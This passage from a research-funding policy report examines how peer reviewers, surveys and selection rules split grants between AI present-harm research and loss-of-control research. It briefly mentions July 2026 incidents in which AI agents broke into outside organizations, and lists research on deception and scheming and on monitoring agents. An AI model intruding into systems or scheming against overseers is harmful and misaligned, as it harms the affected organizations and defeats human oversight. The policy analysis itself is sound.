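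The closest evidence on how experts judge harms that haven't happened comes from biology. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, which concerns research that someone could misuse to cause harm, warns that separate groups could reach radically different conclusions about how to manage the same risks, even after discussion and feedback from the researchers. This is partly because assessors know different things about how likely and how serious the harms are. AI safety reviewers have a different task, since they judge dangers that a project might reduce rather than create. But if the pattern carries over, reviewers of loss-of-control proposals will err in both directions, and the result will depend on who is on the panel.

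### Where the penalty would fall in AI safety

The medical evidence applies to AI safety only if reviewers behave similarly in both fields. This is plausible for general habits such as looking for faults. The renewal figures are less certain to apply, because CIFAR's safety program is new and has few grants to renew. The closest equivalent is its option to extend four alignment projects for a second year. If CIFAR followed NIH's pattern, the least risky of the four would be the most likely to be extended.

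The penalty would fall on loss-of-control work only if that work carried more project risk than competing work. Some of it does, such as a proof about agents that nobody has built, but much of it is ordinary research on existing systems. One of the Canadian projects examines whether retraining can correct misaligned models, and a clear answer either way would be useful. Another studies how software engineers control the coding tools they already use.

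Doubts about a hazard could lower a project's other scores, even if the project itself is unlikely to fail. Gallo and Schmaling found that a flaw in one part of a proposal lowered the marks for parts that had no flaw. Similarly, a reviewer who finds loss of control far-fetched might give the team a lower mark for feasibility or judgment, which would penalize the project as if it were risky. The researchers in these studies did not test whether this happens.

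The applicants matter too. If research on loss of control attracts more young scientists and people from other fields, it will have more of the applicants whom NIH's reviewers treated most harshly. CIFAR's second catalyst call, which led to several projects on disinformation, may instead have drawn such applicants to research on present harms, since a project on AI must have been a change of direction for some of the social scientists and humanities scholars in charge.

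Reviewers would also penalize work on present harms when its methods are more likely to fail. A team that promises to detect deepfakes from future generators takes a bigger technical risk than one that tests how today's agents respond to a shutdown command. A bias project can be risky if it must recruit hundreds of speakers from a community with good reasons to distrust researchers. Under the NIH pattern, reviewers wouldn't penalize a routine benchmark for one more dialect as risky, but they wouldn't reward it as novel either.

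Reviewers' harshness toward proposals in their own specialty could hurt either category. If most of a panel studied speech technology, dialect proposals would face the harshest reviewers. The effect in the medical school experiment was about one point on a ten-point scale, or roughly 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which is more than the 0.10 by which the oversight project won in the earlier scoring example.

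The likely size of the penalty for risky research depends on how competitive the program is. Suppose one category were as risky as NIH's riskiest tenth and the others as safe as its safest tenth. The gaps in renewal rates between those two groups at NIH are between a tenth and a quarter of the usual rate, so a category that deserved eight grants would get six or seven. The same bias takes away a larger share of a category's grants when fewer applicants win. If scores follow a bell curve, a bias that cuts a 50% success rate to 40% would cut an 8% rate to about 5%, and the category would get five grants instead of eight.

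These are extreme cases, because no category consists entirely of very risky projects. Even so, losing three of eight catalyst grants would cost a category $300,000, less than half the funding for one network. In Canada, grant sizes therefore probably moved more money between hazards than any penalty of this kind. Nobody outside the program could detect the penalty, because there are so few awards and no public list of rejected proposals.

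A funder could adapt Gallo and Schmaling's method to test whether the hazard a project addresses affects its feasibility scores. Each reviewer would read a summary of a project on live monitoring of AI agents, with the same team, plan and budget. Half would read that the project protects companies from hackers, and half that it guards against loss of control. Any difference in feasibility scores would have to come from the hazard, since nothing else would differ. A second pair of summaries with a riskier plan would show whether reviewers penalize project risk more when the hazard is speculative.

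If reviewers' scores varied as much as those in the medical school experiment, such a test would need a little over 300 reviewers per version to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference on a ten-point scale. Two versions would need more than 600, about as many as Gallo and Schmaling recruited and four times as many as AISI used for its systemic grants.

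## Who reviews, and how their fields disagree

A funder can change which projects win by choosing different reviewers, even if every reviewer is careful and fair. In the earlier scoring example, the oversight project beat the bias project only if its average impact score was above about 3.71. Suppose five reviewers agree on every score except the oversight project's impact, which those who work on present harms rate 3 and those who work on alignment rate 5. The oversight project then wins if at least two of the five work on alignment.

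If the funder draws the five reviewers at random from a large pool, the oversight project has a 26% chance of winning when a fifth of the pool works on alignment and an 81% chance when half of it does. Whoever recruits the pool therefore strongly influences the result, probably without thinking of recruitment as a decision about which hazards to fund.

### Recruiting reviewers in Canada and Britain

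CIFAR required a social scientist or humanities scholar to lead each sociotechnical project, but its call sets no such rule for the Research Council and outside experts who score the proposals. It also doesn't name the outside experts or their fields. The program's co-directors are Papernot, a computer scientist who works on security and privacy, and Régis, a law professor.

A reviewer's field could matter a good deal in this competition. CIFAR invites scholars to take part in "critically engaging the concepts, histories, and practices of safety". A historian might find such a project overdue, while an engineer might think it would do nothing to make an AI system safer. Winners must present their findings at a Research Council meeting, so council members can learn how their choices turned out, but outside experts who review for a single round may never find out.

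Britain recruited many of its reviewers through an open invitation. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, helped AISI run the systemic safety competition. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), an online sign-up form open from October 15 to November 25, invited researchers, people in industry and charities, and members of UKRI's existing pool of reviewers. The form set no quota for any field, so the mix of fields depended at least partly on who volunteered.

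Reviewers had one week to score applications, and UKRI expected each of them to spend about three hours on the work. With 150 reviewers and 300 applications, that is an hour and a half per application. If three people read each one, each would have had about half an hour for it. A reviewer from another field can't check much of a proposal's method in that time, and is likely to rely on a general sense of whether the problem matters.

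The expert panel and then the AI Safety Institute (AISI) chose among the proposals the volunteers had shortlisted. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, AISI would be guided by the panel's recommendations and the program's objectives. But if the volunteers undervalued a whole category, the panel had little chance to correct them, because it never assessed the three quarters of applications they had removed.

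### What specialists add to a panel

A funder that replaces specialist reviewers with outsiders, to keep reviewers from favoring their own subject, could end up with worse projects. The economist Danielle Li studied NIH review committees in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She treated an applicant as close to a reviewer's area if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also biased in favor of them, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

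This seems to contradict the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own specialty. But those reviewers didn't know who the applicants were and never met one another, while NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and argued about proposals in committee. The two studies could both be right if specialists are hard on ideas in their area but generous to colleagues whose work they use.

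For a program with a mixed budget, Li's result means that adding a dialect specialist makes the panel better at telling good dialect proposals from bad ones, but may also lead it to fund more dialect proposals. A funder could try to offset that increase by adding a specialist in loss of control, but the two specialists may not be equally generous to their own fields.

Panels also have customs for judging proposals outside most members' fields. In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied American panels that award grants and fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. Panelists usually deferred to the colleague whose field covered a proposal, and tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline.

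Deferring to specialists makes sense when a panel chooses among proposals in one field. But if only one panelist works on loss of control, that person's opinion may decide every proposal on the subject. Deference also doesn't help the panel award the last grant when one specialist backs the dialect project, another backs the oversight project, and neither has special authority on the other's hazard.

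*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the further apart a proposal's fields were, the less likely it was to be funded. One possible explanation is that a proposal combining fields may have no reviewer inclined to defend it, or may have two specialists who each find fault with the half they understand. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers were unfair or whether such projects are harder to design well.

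CIFAR's criteria slightly favor teams that mix disciplines, since an extra point for that mix adds 0.10 to the total. But a reviewer who takes a point off feasibility because half the method is unfamiliar subtracts 0.15, which more than cancels the gain.

### Two research communities

Most researchers who study AI's harms belong to either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers who worried about machines more intelligent than people, and to a later list of technical problems such as supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and concentrates on fairness, accountability and transparency. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly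 specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look for an existing injustice that the system reproduces.

Roytburg and Miller measured how much the communities work together. They collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who wrote papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about 50% would.

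Yet the two groups overlap. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both fields. That doesn't make them experts in both, but it suggests that a funder could find more than a few reviewers able to follow both kinds of proposal.

The study warns that links between the fields depend on a few people, but most of this concentration would be expected in any field where a few people publish a great deal. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

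Co-authorship also misses people who read one another's work without writing together. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, and the model placed 95.4% of all the papers in a category named "disengagement".

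That category covers very different papers. A paper on making image recognition work in fog has no particular reason to discuss racial bias, so leaving it out isn't a refusal to engage. Scoring was also difficult. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model until they read its explanations and revised some of their own scores. The finding that most papers stay within one field is probably reliable, but the exact counts in the small remaining categories are less so.

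Only 163 papers engaged with the other field or combined its ideas with their own in any depth. Of these, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 rejected the other field's framing. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject it. Among the 163, about three quarters of the papers from each field questioned what tests of AI systems can establish. Reviewers from the two fields might therefore agree on whether a proposed test measures what the applicant claims, even if they disagree about the hazard.

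The connecting papers also often dealt with whose values an AI system should follow, a question close to the Canadian project on alignment with diverse public values. None of the 59 dealt with technical robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. An ethics specialist reviewing a robustness proposal would have little to rely on except a colleague's opinion.

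A funder also can't assume that every safety researcher worries about extinction. An earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a large body of safety research on practical problems with existing systems. They argue that treating the field as a response to existential risk drives away people who care about safety for other reasons. A panel with one ethics researcher and one safety researcher may therefore look balanced but include nobody who has thought much about loss of control.

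### The case each side makes

The case for putting present harms first is partly about evidence and partly about justice. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them on what would be constructive: "Serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the same case that year in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

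Roytburg and Miller call the fuller version the distraction argument. Talent, money and attention are limited, and existing harms fall most heavily on marginalized people. If society deals with speculative dangers first, those people must wait for fair treatment until someone declares the future safe, which may never happen. Some ethics researchers add that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. The July 2026 incidents, in which agents broke into outside organizations, weakened that last point but don't affect the argument about justice.

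Those who put catastrophic risk first have their own well-known statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads in May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If machines far more intelligent than people could bring either enormous benefits or a permanent catastrophe, people have to work out how to make them safe before they exist, because nobody could try again after a failure.

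People on this side also complain that ethics research is hard to act on, because an engineer who hears a call for justice or inclusion may not know what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair for some work, but it doesn't apply to the dialect project, which aims to reduce a measurable error rate. The distraction argument likewise doesn't apply to the oversight project, which studies agents that companies already use.

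Both arguments are about whole fields, but a reviewer has to judge single projects. Someone could accept that extinction matters more than anything else and still think that a particular oversight project would achieve nothing. Neither argument includes an estimate of what another $100,000 would achieve if spent on present harms or on loss of control.

### Surveys that rank research topics

A funder might try to avoid choosing between the two communities by asking a large group of experts what to fund. The closest thing to such a poll is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics in AI reliability and security, but only 53 took part.

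Respondents rated each topic from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

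| Topic | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models' dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
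| Testing models' skill at cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Why very large models still generalize well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| How training methods steer what models learn | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |
| Fairness (six topics) | Too few ratings | Too few ratings | None |

The first five rows show the highest-ranked topics, and the next three show the lowest. Practical testing and monitoring scored high and theory scored low, but the exact order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top topic a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth place. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated it and largely agreed, which is encouraging for the oversight project.

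The last row matters most to a program like Canada's. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 topics that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, including all 20 topics under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Respondents chose which categories to rate, and hardly anyone chose these, even after O'Brien and colleagues wrote to 45 more experts in neglected areas. So the survey doesn't show how experts rate research into dialect bias. A funder who looked only at the ranking could easily mistake the missing ratings for low scores.

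The choice of people explains much of this. O'Brien and colleagues started with people who had written key papers on their list of technical topics, and they deliberately left policy and sociotechnical work off that list. Of those who described their background, 84% were in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have underrepresented views on privacy and fairness. Their definition of importance would also have made such concerns harder to rate highly, because it referred to 100 deaths, and a speech tool that fails some of its users rarely causes that many.

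Because reviewers were asked to rate only what they knew, specialists in monitoring rated monitoring and theorists rated theory. If reviewers favor their own area, as Li found at NIH, then even the ranking of topics that did get scores partly reflects how enthusiastic each group of specialists is about its own work.

Saeri and colleagues had a much larger panel but the same difficulty. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters out of 272. All the experts could then choose, from the full list, the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside one's own field may be more vivid, or that the severity scale missed something people care about.

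They also report that 79% of their experts were from Europe or North America. Few members of such a panel could say from experience how it harms a speaker of Nigerian Pidgin when a platform labels ordinary speech as toxic.

The content of a consensus document also depends on who takes part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drew research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and similar documents. Its organizers then revised the text with a 14-member steering committee and conference participants. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, is on the committee. That report's 2026 edition had already dropped bias from its scope, so agreement among these experts is weak evidence that bias deserves less money than the topics they kept.

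A survey's wording can blur the division between the fields. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for AI safety, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the 2021 survey described safety as making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what its operator intends. Someone who works on bias in speech tools could agree with that without thinking about loss of control, and the researchers who ran the survey caution that the two surveys' different definitions may account for the rise.

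### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument includes a testable claim that attention to existential risk makes people care less about harms already happening. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

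The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that measured it on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

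One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop fell just short of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no drop. The experiments also measured only how people responded right after reading a few short texts, so years of alarming coverage could have a different effect.

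Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show what happens to research money. People can become more worried about two things at once, but a program with $27 million can spend more of it on one only by spending less on the other. Officials, panelists and donors divide the money, and they may respond more to lobbying, colleagues or a minister's interests than to headlines. A funder could move its whole budget to alignment even if public concern about dialect bias didn't change.

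Some alignment money, like OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project, was probably never available for work on present harms, so it would be the opposite mistake to treat every dollar for alignment as taken from that work. Attention can also shift from loss of control to present harms, as it may have in February 2025, when the Canadian program's directors put current and emerging risks ahead of long-term ones.

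A better test would compare how the same funder divided its money before and after a sudden rise in attention to catastrophic risk. The incidents of July 2026 caused such a rise, and all 24 of the Canadian awards counted earlier came before it. CIFAR's next awards could show whether the division changes, but only if its eligibility rules and grant sizes stay roughly the same, since a change in either could shift more money than the added attention did.

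## Selection rules that change which projects win

After reviewers score the proposals, the funder needs a rule for turning the scores into a list of winners, and different rules can produce different winners from the same scores. Most funders average each proposal's scores and fund projects from the highest average down until the money runs out. Funders who tried other rules mostly wanted to support riskier research, treat applicants more fairly or save time. None of the trials described here compared present harms with loss of control.

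### Averages and disagreement

Suppose four reviewers each give the dialect project a 4. Two of them give the oversight project a 5 and the other two give it a 2. The averages are 4.0 and 3.5, so the dialect project wins.

That result makes sense if reviewers differ only through random error, because averaging cancels much of it. But the two who gave a 5 may think loss of control is a serious danger, while the two who gave a 2 think it is far-fetched. The average of 3.5 then hides a disagreement the funder might want to know about.

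*Choose Your Moments* tested whether scientists would rely on average reviewer scores if they chose which projects to fund. In the study, 313 biomedical scientists with NIH grants ranked projects, four at a time. Each project had a real title and abstract and 30 invented reviewer scores on a nine-point scale. The scientists preferred projects with higher averages but also liked some disagreement among reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) was higher by 1.

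That preference would almost make the oversight project win. Converted to a nine-point scale, the dialect project's scores are four 7s and the oversight project's are 9, 9, 3 and 3. The averages are 7 and 6. The oversight project's variance of 9 adds 0.9 points, so it loses by 6.9 to 7.

Rankings that took account of scientists' preference for projects that divide reviewers would have changed about 5% of funding decisions across four sets of scores. The figure rose to 10% when the rankings used the preferences of scientists who worked closer to a project's subject, because they valued disagreement more. Those furthest from the subject gave it almost no weight. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. The projects they dropped had divided reviewers more than the ones they kept, so scientists may not favor disagreement when a program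 has few grants to give.

These experiments measured what scientists prefer, not which projects turn out well, and only about 9% of the people contacted completed them. A bonus for disagreement also poses a problem for a program with a mixed budget. If reviewers disagree about whether loss of control is likely, every proposal on the subject, good or bad, will get scattered scores. The bonus would then move money toward the whole category without anyone deciding to do so.

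The variance bonus can also raise a project's value when a hostile reviewer lowers its score. At the rate the scientists accepted, a project with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 2 is worth 8.17 points. If the last reviewer gives it a 1 instead, it is worth 8.20. It is safer to use variance only to break ties, which the researchers suggest as a rough substitute. Ties are common enough for this to matter. In one simulation of NIH review, five proposals near the top of the list had the same average.

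### A champion's vote

Some funders give reviewers a champion's vote, which lets a reviewer guarantee a grant to one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. In the example, either of the two reviewers who gave the oversight project a 5 could use this vote to get it funded. UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), a study of 38 changes that funders have made to the usual process, found three funders that had tried a champion's vote.

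At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, reviewers used the vote for 11 of 183 possible grants, or 6%. The vote also saved time in meetings when two camps could not agree. The winners there and at Denmark's Villum Foundation included more early-career researchers and some proposals that would have lost on their scores. But both foundations also make applications anonymous, which may explain part of the change. At the Austrian Science Fund, no panelist used the vote in any of three competitions. The fund thinks they feared for their reputations if colleagues disagreed with their choice.

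The case for a champion's vote depends on how much one bad review hurts a proposal. *Choose Your Moments* cites a British analysis in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%. In the paper's own experiment, though, a very low score hurt a project about as much as a very high score helped it. A champion's vote therefore makes more sense for panels that look for faults, as Oxley found many do, than for a funder that ranks proposals by average score.

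In a mixed program, the vote would protect work on an unpopular hazard as long as one panelist took it seriously. It could also let whoever recruits the panel control the whole decision. If five panelists had one vote each and there were six grants, personal favorites could take five of them. A single vote shared by the panel would limit this, but it wouldn't help when the dialect project and the oversight project each have a champion and only one grant remains.

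UKRI's review also warns of cronyism and recommends hiding applicants' names. This would be difficult for CIFAR, which scores applicants' research excellence. AI safety is also a small field, so reviewers might recognize a team from its topic even without names.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

Partial randomization means drawing lots among proposals that reviewers placed in the same quality band. Typically the funder pays for everything in the top band, rejects everything in the bottom band and draws from the middle band. The reasoning is that reviewers can usually recognize the best and worst proposals, but their ranking of those in the upper middle is close to arbitrary.

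The AI Safety Institute told applicants to Britain's systemic safety competition that it might draw lots to decide which proposals reached the expert panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* credits the shortlist to outside reviewers and doesn't mention a lottery, so the more than 200 applicants who missed the shortlist can't tell from the announcement whether they lost on their scores or by chance.

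The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, has used lotteries openly since 2023. Its Pushing the Frontiers scheme received 606 applications over four rounds and made 112 awards. UKRI's *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'* compares the scheme with those it replaced. White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of applicants from other ethnic groups under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one.

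Roughly three of the seven points of improvement were luck, since UKRI calculated that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. NERC also changed several other parts of its process at the same time. Gaps by sex and disability narrowed too, and UKRI (2025), a plain-language summary of the analysis, reports that the remaining gaps are typically about half their earlier size. But none of the three changes was statistically significant. If the two systems were equally biased, there would still be a one in eight chance of all three gaps narrowing.

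A lottery also can't help proposals that reviewers score too low to enter it, and more data would not remove this limit. UKRI modeled a much wider lottery that included every proposal the panel had judged fundable, and found that even this could do little to close the gaps, because applicants from underrepresented groups were more likely to have scores below the fundable level.

The same limit would apply to a hazard that reviewers undervalue. In the earlier example, reviewers took a full point off each of the ten control proposals, so drawing six winners from the ten highest scorers would still give every grant to bias proposals. With a smaller deduction, three control proposals might reach a band of twelve. Control proposals would then win 1.5 of the six grants on average, compared with three if the band contained six proposals of each kind.

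Even a fair lottery can produce a lopsided result when there are few grants. If a program draws its last two grants from a band of five bias proposals and five control proposals, both go to the same category 44% of the time. Separate draws for each category would prevent that, but the program would first have to decide how many grants each category gets.

In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram describe a small trial at the University of Leeds with proposals that were nearly as hard to compare. The applications, to a fund for improving research culture, varied widely in aims and methods, which made them difficult to rank. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each one. Of 26 new applications, six passed every question and won funding. Six more passed five questions and entered a draw, but there was only enough money for one of them.

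The Leeds process needed 14 reviewers instead of the previous year's 20, and all of them finished their reviews. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, seven said the lottery hadn't affected their decision to apply and three said it had made them less inclined to apply. At the British Academy, by contrast, applications rose by 32% after it began to draw lots among all applications above a quality threshold. A lottery can change who applies as well as who wins, but it is hard to predict whether it will attract or deter applicants.

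Funders also disagree about how much to tell applicants. The Swiss National Science Foundation tells both winners and losers when a lottery helped decide the result. The Volkswagen Foundation kept the method behind each award private, because applicants worried about having to credit their success to luck.

Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, objects that a band's edges are arbitrary. If a difference of 0.2 marks is too small to count, he asks, why should a difference of one mark, or ten, count? A funder can answer by basing the band's width on evidence of the random error in its reviewers' scores. Suppose individual scores typically differ from a proposal's true merit by one point. With five reviewers for each proposal, the difference between two averages will typically be off by about 0.6 points. The oversight project's lead of 0.10 in the earlier scoring example is far smaller than that,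 but a lead of two points would be very unlikely to come from random error alone.

The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, concludes in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence doesn't yet show lotteries to be highly effective. However, they cost little to run and spare a panel from arguing over distinctions it can't make. For the reviewer with one grant left, a coin toss would be a reasonable way to choose between the two projects. Over many rounds, though, it would give bias and loss of control equal shares of these last grants, so using it is also a decision about how to divide the money between hazards.

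### Scoring and then ranking

Reviewers can also score every proposal and then rank their favorites. The ranking breaks ties and removes differences in strictness, since a harsh reviewer and a generous one can both put the same project first. But it doesn't show how strongly each reviewer prefers that project.

| Reviewer | Dialect project | Oversight project | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Oversight |
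| B | 3 | 4 | Oversight |
| C | 5 | 2 | Dialect |
| **Result** | **Average 3.33** | **Average 3.00** | **Oversight, 2 to 1** |

The dialect project wins on average score, but the oversight project wins on rankings. The average is the better guide if C has found a serious flaw in the oversight project, and the ranking is better if C just uses more of the scale than the others. A cautious funder could keep the average as its main rule and use rankings only to break ties or near-ties.

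Ranking has an advantage over scoring in a mixed program because it makes reviewers compare hazards directly. A reviewer can give two projects a 4 without deciding which matters more, but has to decide when ranking them. This works only if the same people read both kinds of proposal. If specialists in speech technology rank the dialect proposals and alignment researchers rank the oversight proposals, the funder ends up with two lists and no way to merge them.

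### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed review, every applicant must review some of the competing proposals. Britain now uses the method to allocate time on its public AI computers. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, each applicant reviews up to five other proposals within three to four weeks and rates each from one to five stars. Applicants who miss the deadline, or who repeatedly give poor scores without good reasons, have their own proposals rejected.

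Applicants who review rival proposals have a motive to mark them down. UKRI's *Next-generation AI* (2026), the rules for a competition on making AI systems explainable, removes most of that motive by dividing proposals into two pools. Each team reviews about eight proposals, all from the other pool, and no two teams review each other. UKRI ranks each pool separately by average score, so a team cannot improve its own rank by giving low scores. Independent moderators advise on scores that diverge widely or look unjustified.

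The main benefit is a large supply of reviewers. In its trial, the UK Metascience Unit found that the process was 53 to 65% faster than a typical UKRI competition. It also found that the consistency of average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If extra reviewers help at the rate those figures imply, five would give about 0.5 and eight between 0.6 and 0.7.

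Extra reviewers don't correct an error that most of them share. Distributed review also ties the mix of reviewers to the mix of applicants. A call that attracts mostly social scientists would also have mostly social scientists as reviewers, so its wording would affect both who applies and who judges the applications.

Applicants in the British trial doubted the reviewers' expertise. Coe reports that 66.2% of those surveyed strongly or very strongly disagreed that the process would give them appropriate reviewers. More reassuring evidence comes from a scheme described in UKRI's review, in which 201 people, some of them applicants, wrote 614 reviews. The applicants' scores correlated with those of the other reviewers.

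The same review describes a 2013 experiment at the US National Science Foundation in which each applicant ranked seven competing proposals. To discourage cheating, the foundation gave applicants bonus points for assessments that matched other reviewers'. This saved time and money, but it also gave reviewers a reason to guess the majority view, which could hurt unconventional ideas. In a program that funds work on both present harms and loss of control, an applicant who took an unpopular hazard seriously would lose bonus points for saying so. UKRI's two pools protect against cheating without rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other.

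The program could also split the two pools by hazard, with all the bias proposals in one and all the control proposals in the other, so that each field judges the other's work. As with envelopes, a shared dislike of one hazard would not change the ranking, but no proposal would have a specialist reviewer.

### Balancing the list at the end

A final portfolio step lets staff choose from a shortlist so that the winners together cover the program's subjects. The UK AI Security Institute chose the winners of Britain's systemic safety competition this way and describes them as a portfolio covering "a diverse range of focus areas", from privacy to workers' skills.

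A program can fund a wider range of work with little loss of quality. Suppose a panel's six highest-scoring projects are all about bias, with scores of 4.5, 4.4, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0, and the next two are control projects with 3.9 and 3.8. If staff replace the last two bias projects with the two control projects, the average score of the winners falls from 4.25 to 4.18. The change may improve the portfolio if the bias projects overlap or other funders already cover their subjects.

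The UK AI Security Institute named the 20 winners but not the panel's ranking, so outsiders can't tell how closely its staff followed the panel. An applicant rejected at this stage wouldn't know whether the proposal was weak, its category was crowded or a minister preferred other projects. UKRI's review raises the same concern about leaving decisions to program managers.

A program could preserve more transparency by publishing limits on staff changes in advance. It might let staff replace at most two of six winners, only with proposals that scored within 0.3 points of those they displace, and require a written reason for each change. Afterward it could report how many changes staff made and which categories gained, without naming the losers. Both swaps in the example would be within the 0.3-point limit, since they pair 4.1 with 3.9 and 4.0 with 3.8.

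A formal quota applied after ranking would be more predictable, but UKRI's review found no funder that had used one at this stage and gave the evidence one star out of four. Champion's votes, partial randomization, distributed review and program managers' discretion each got three stars. The stars rate the strength of the evidence, not how well a method works.

The table matches each rule to four faults: random error in scores, the penalty for risky research, reviewers' bias for or against their own specialty, and an unintended imbalance between categories.

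| Rule | Random error | Penalty for risk | Specialty bias | Imbalance between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | Reduces it as reviewers are added | No help | Helps only if reviewers come from several fields | No help |
| Bonus for disagreement | Can mistake it for real disagreement | Helps projects that divide reviewers | Little help | Favors whichever hazard reviewers dispute most |
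| Champion's vote | No help | Helps if reviewers are willing to use it | Can make favoritism worse | Helps only a category with a champion on the panel |
| Partial randomization | Stops tiny differences from deciding awards | Helps only proposals that reach the band | Helps only within the band | Helps only with separate draws |
| Scoring, then ranking | Breaks ties and removes differences in strictness | No help | No help | Makes reviewers compare hazards but doesn't set shares |
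| Distributed review | Reduces it by adding reviewers | No help; rewards for consensus could make it worse | Depends on who applies | Tends to repeat the balance of the applicant pool |
| Final portfolio step | No help | Helps if staff accept risk | Staff can correct it if they notice it | Corrects it directly, within the shortlist |

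## What private funders' records and field-wide counts show

A team that loses in one competition can take its proposal to another funder, so the money each hazard gets depends on private donors as well as public programs. Private donors now give far more than Canada's $27 million. Most of them fund work on either catastrophic risks or AI's present effects on society, but not both, so their staff seldom review proposals on both dialect bias and overseeing agents.

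### Funders focused on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training researchers and starting organizations, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

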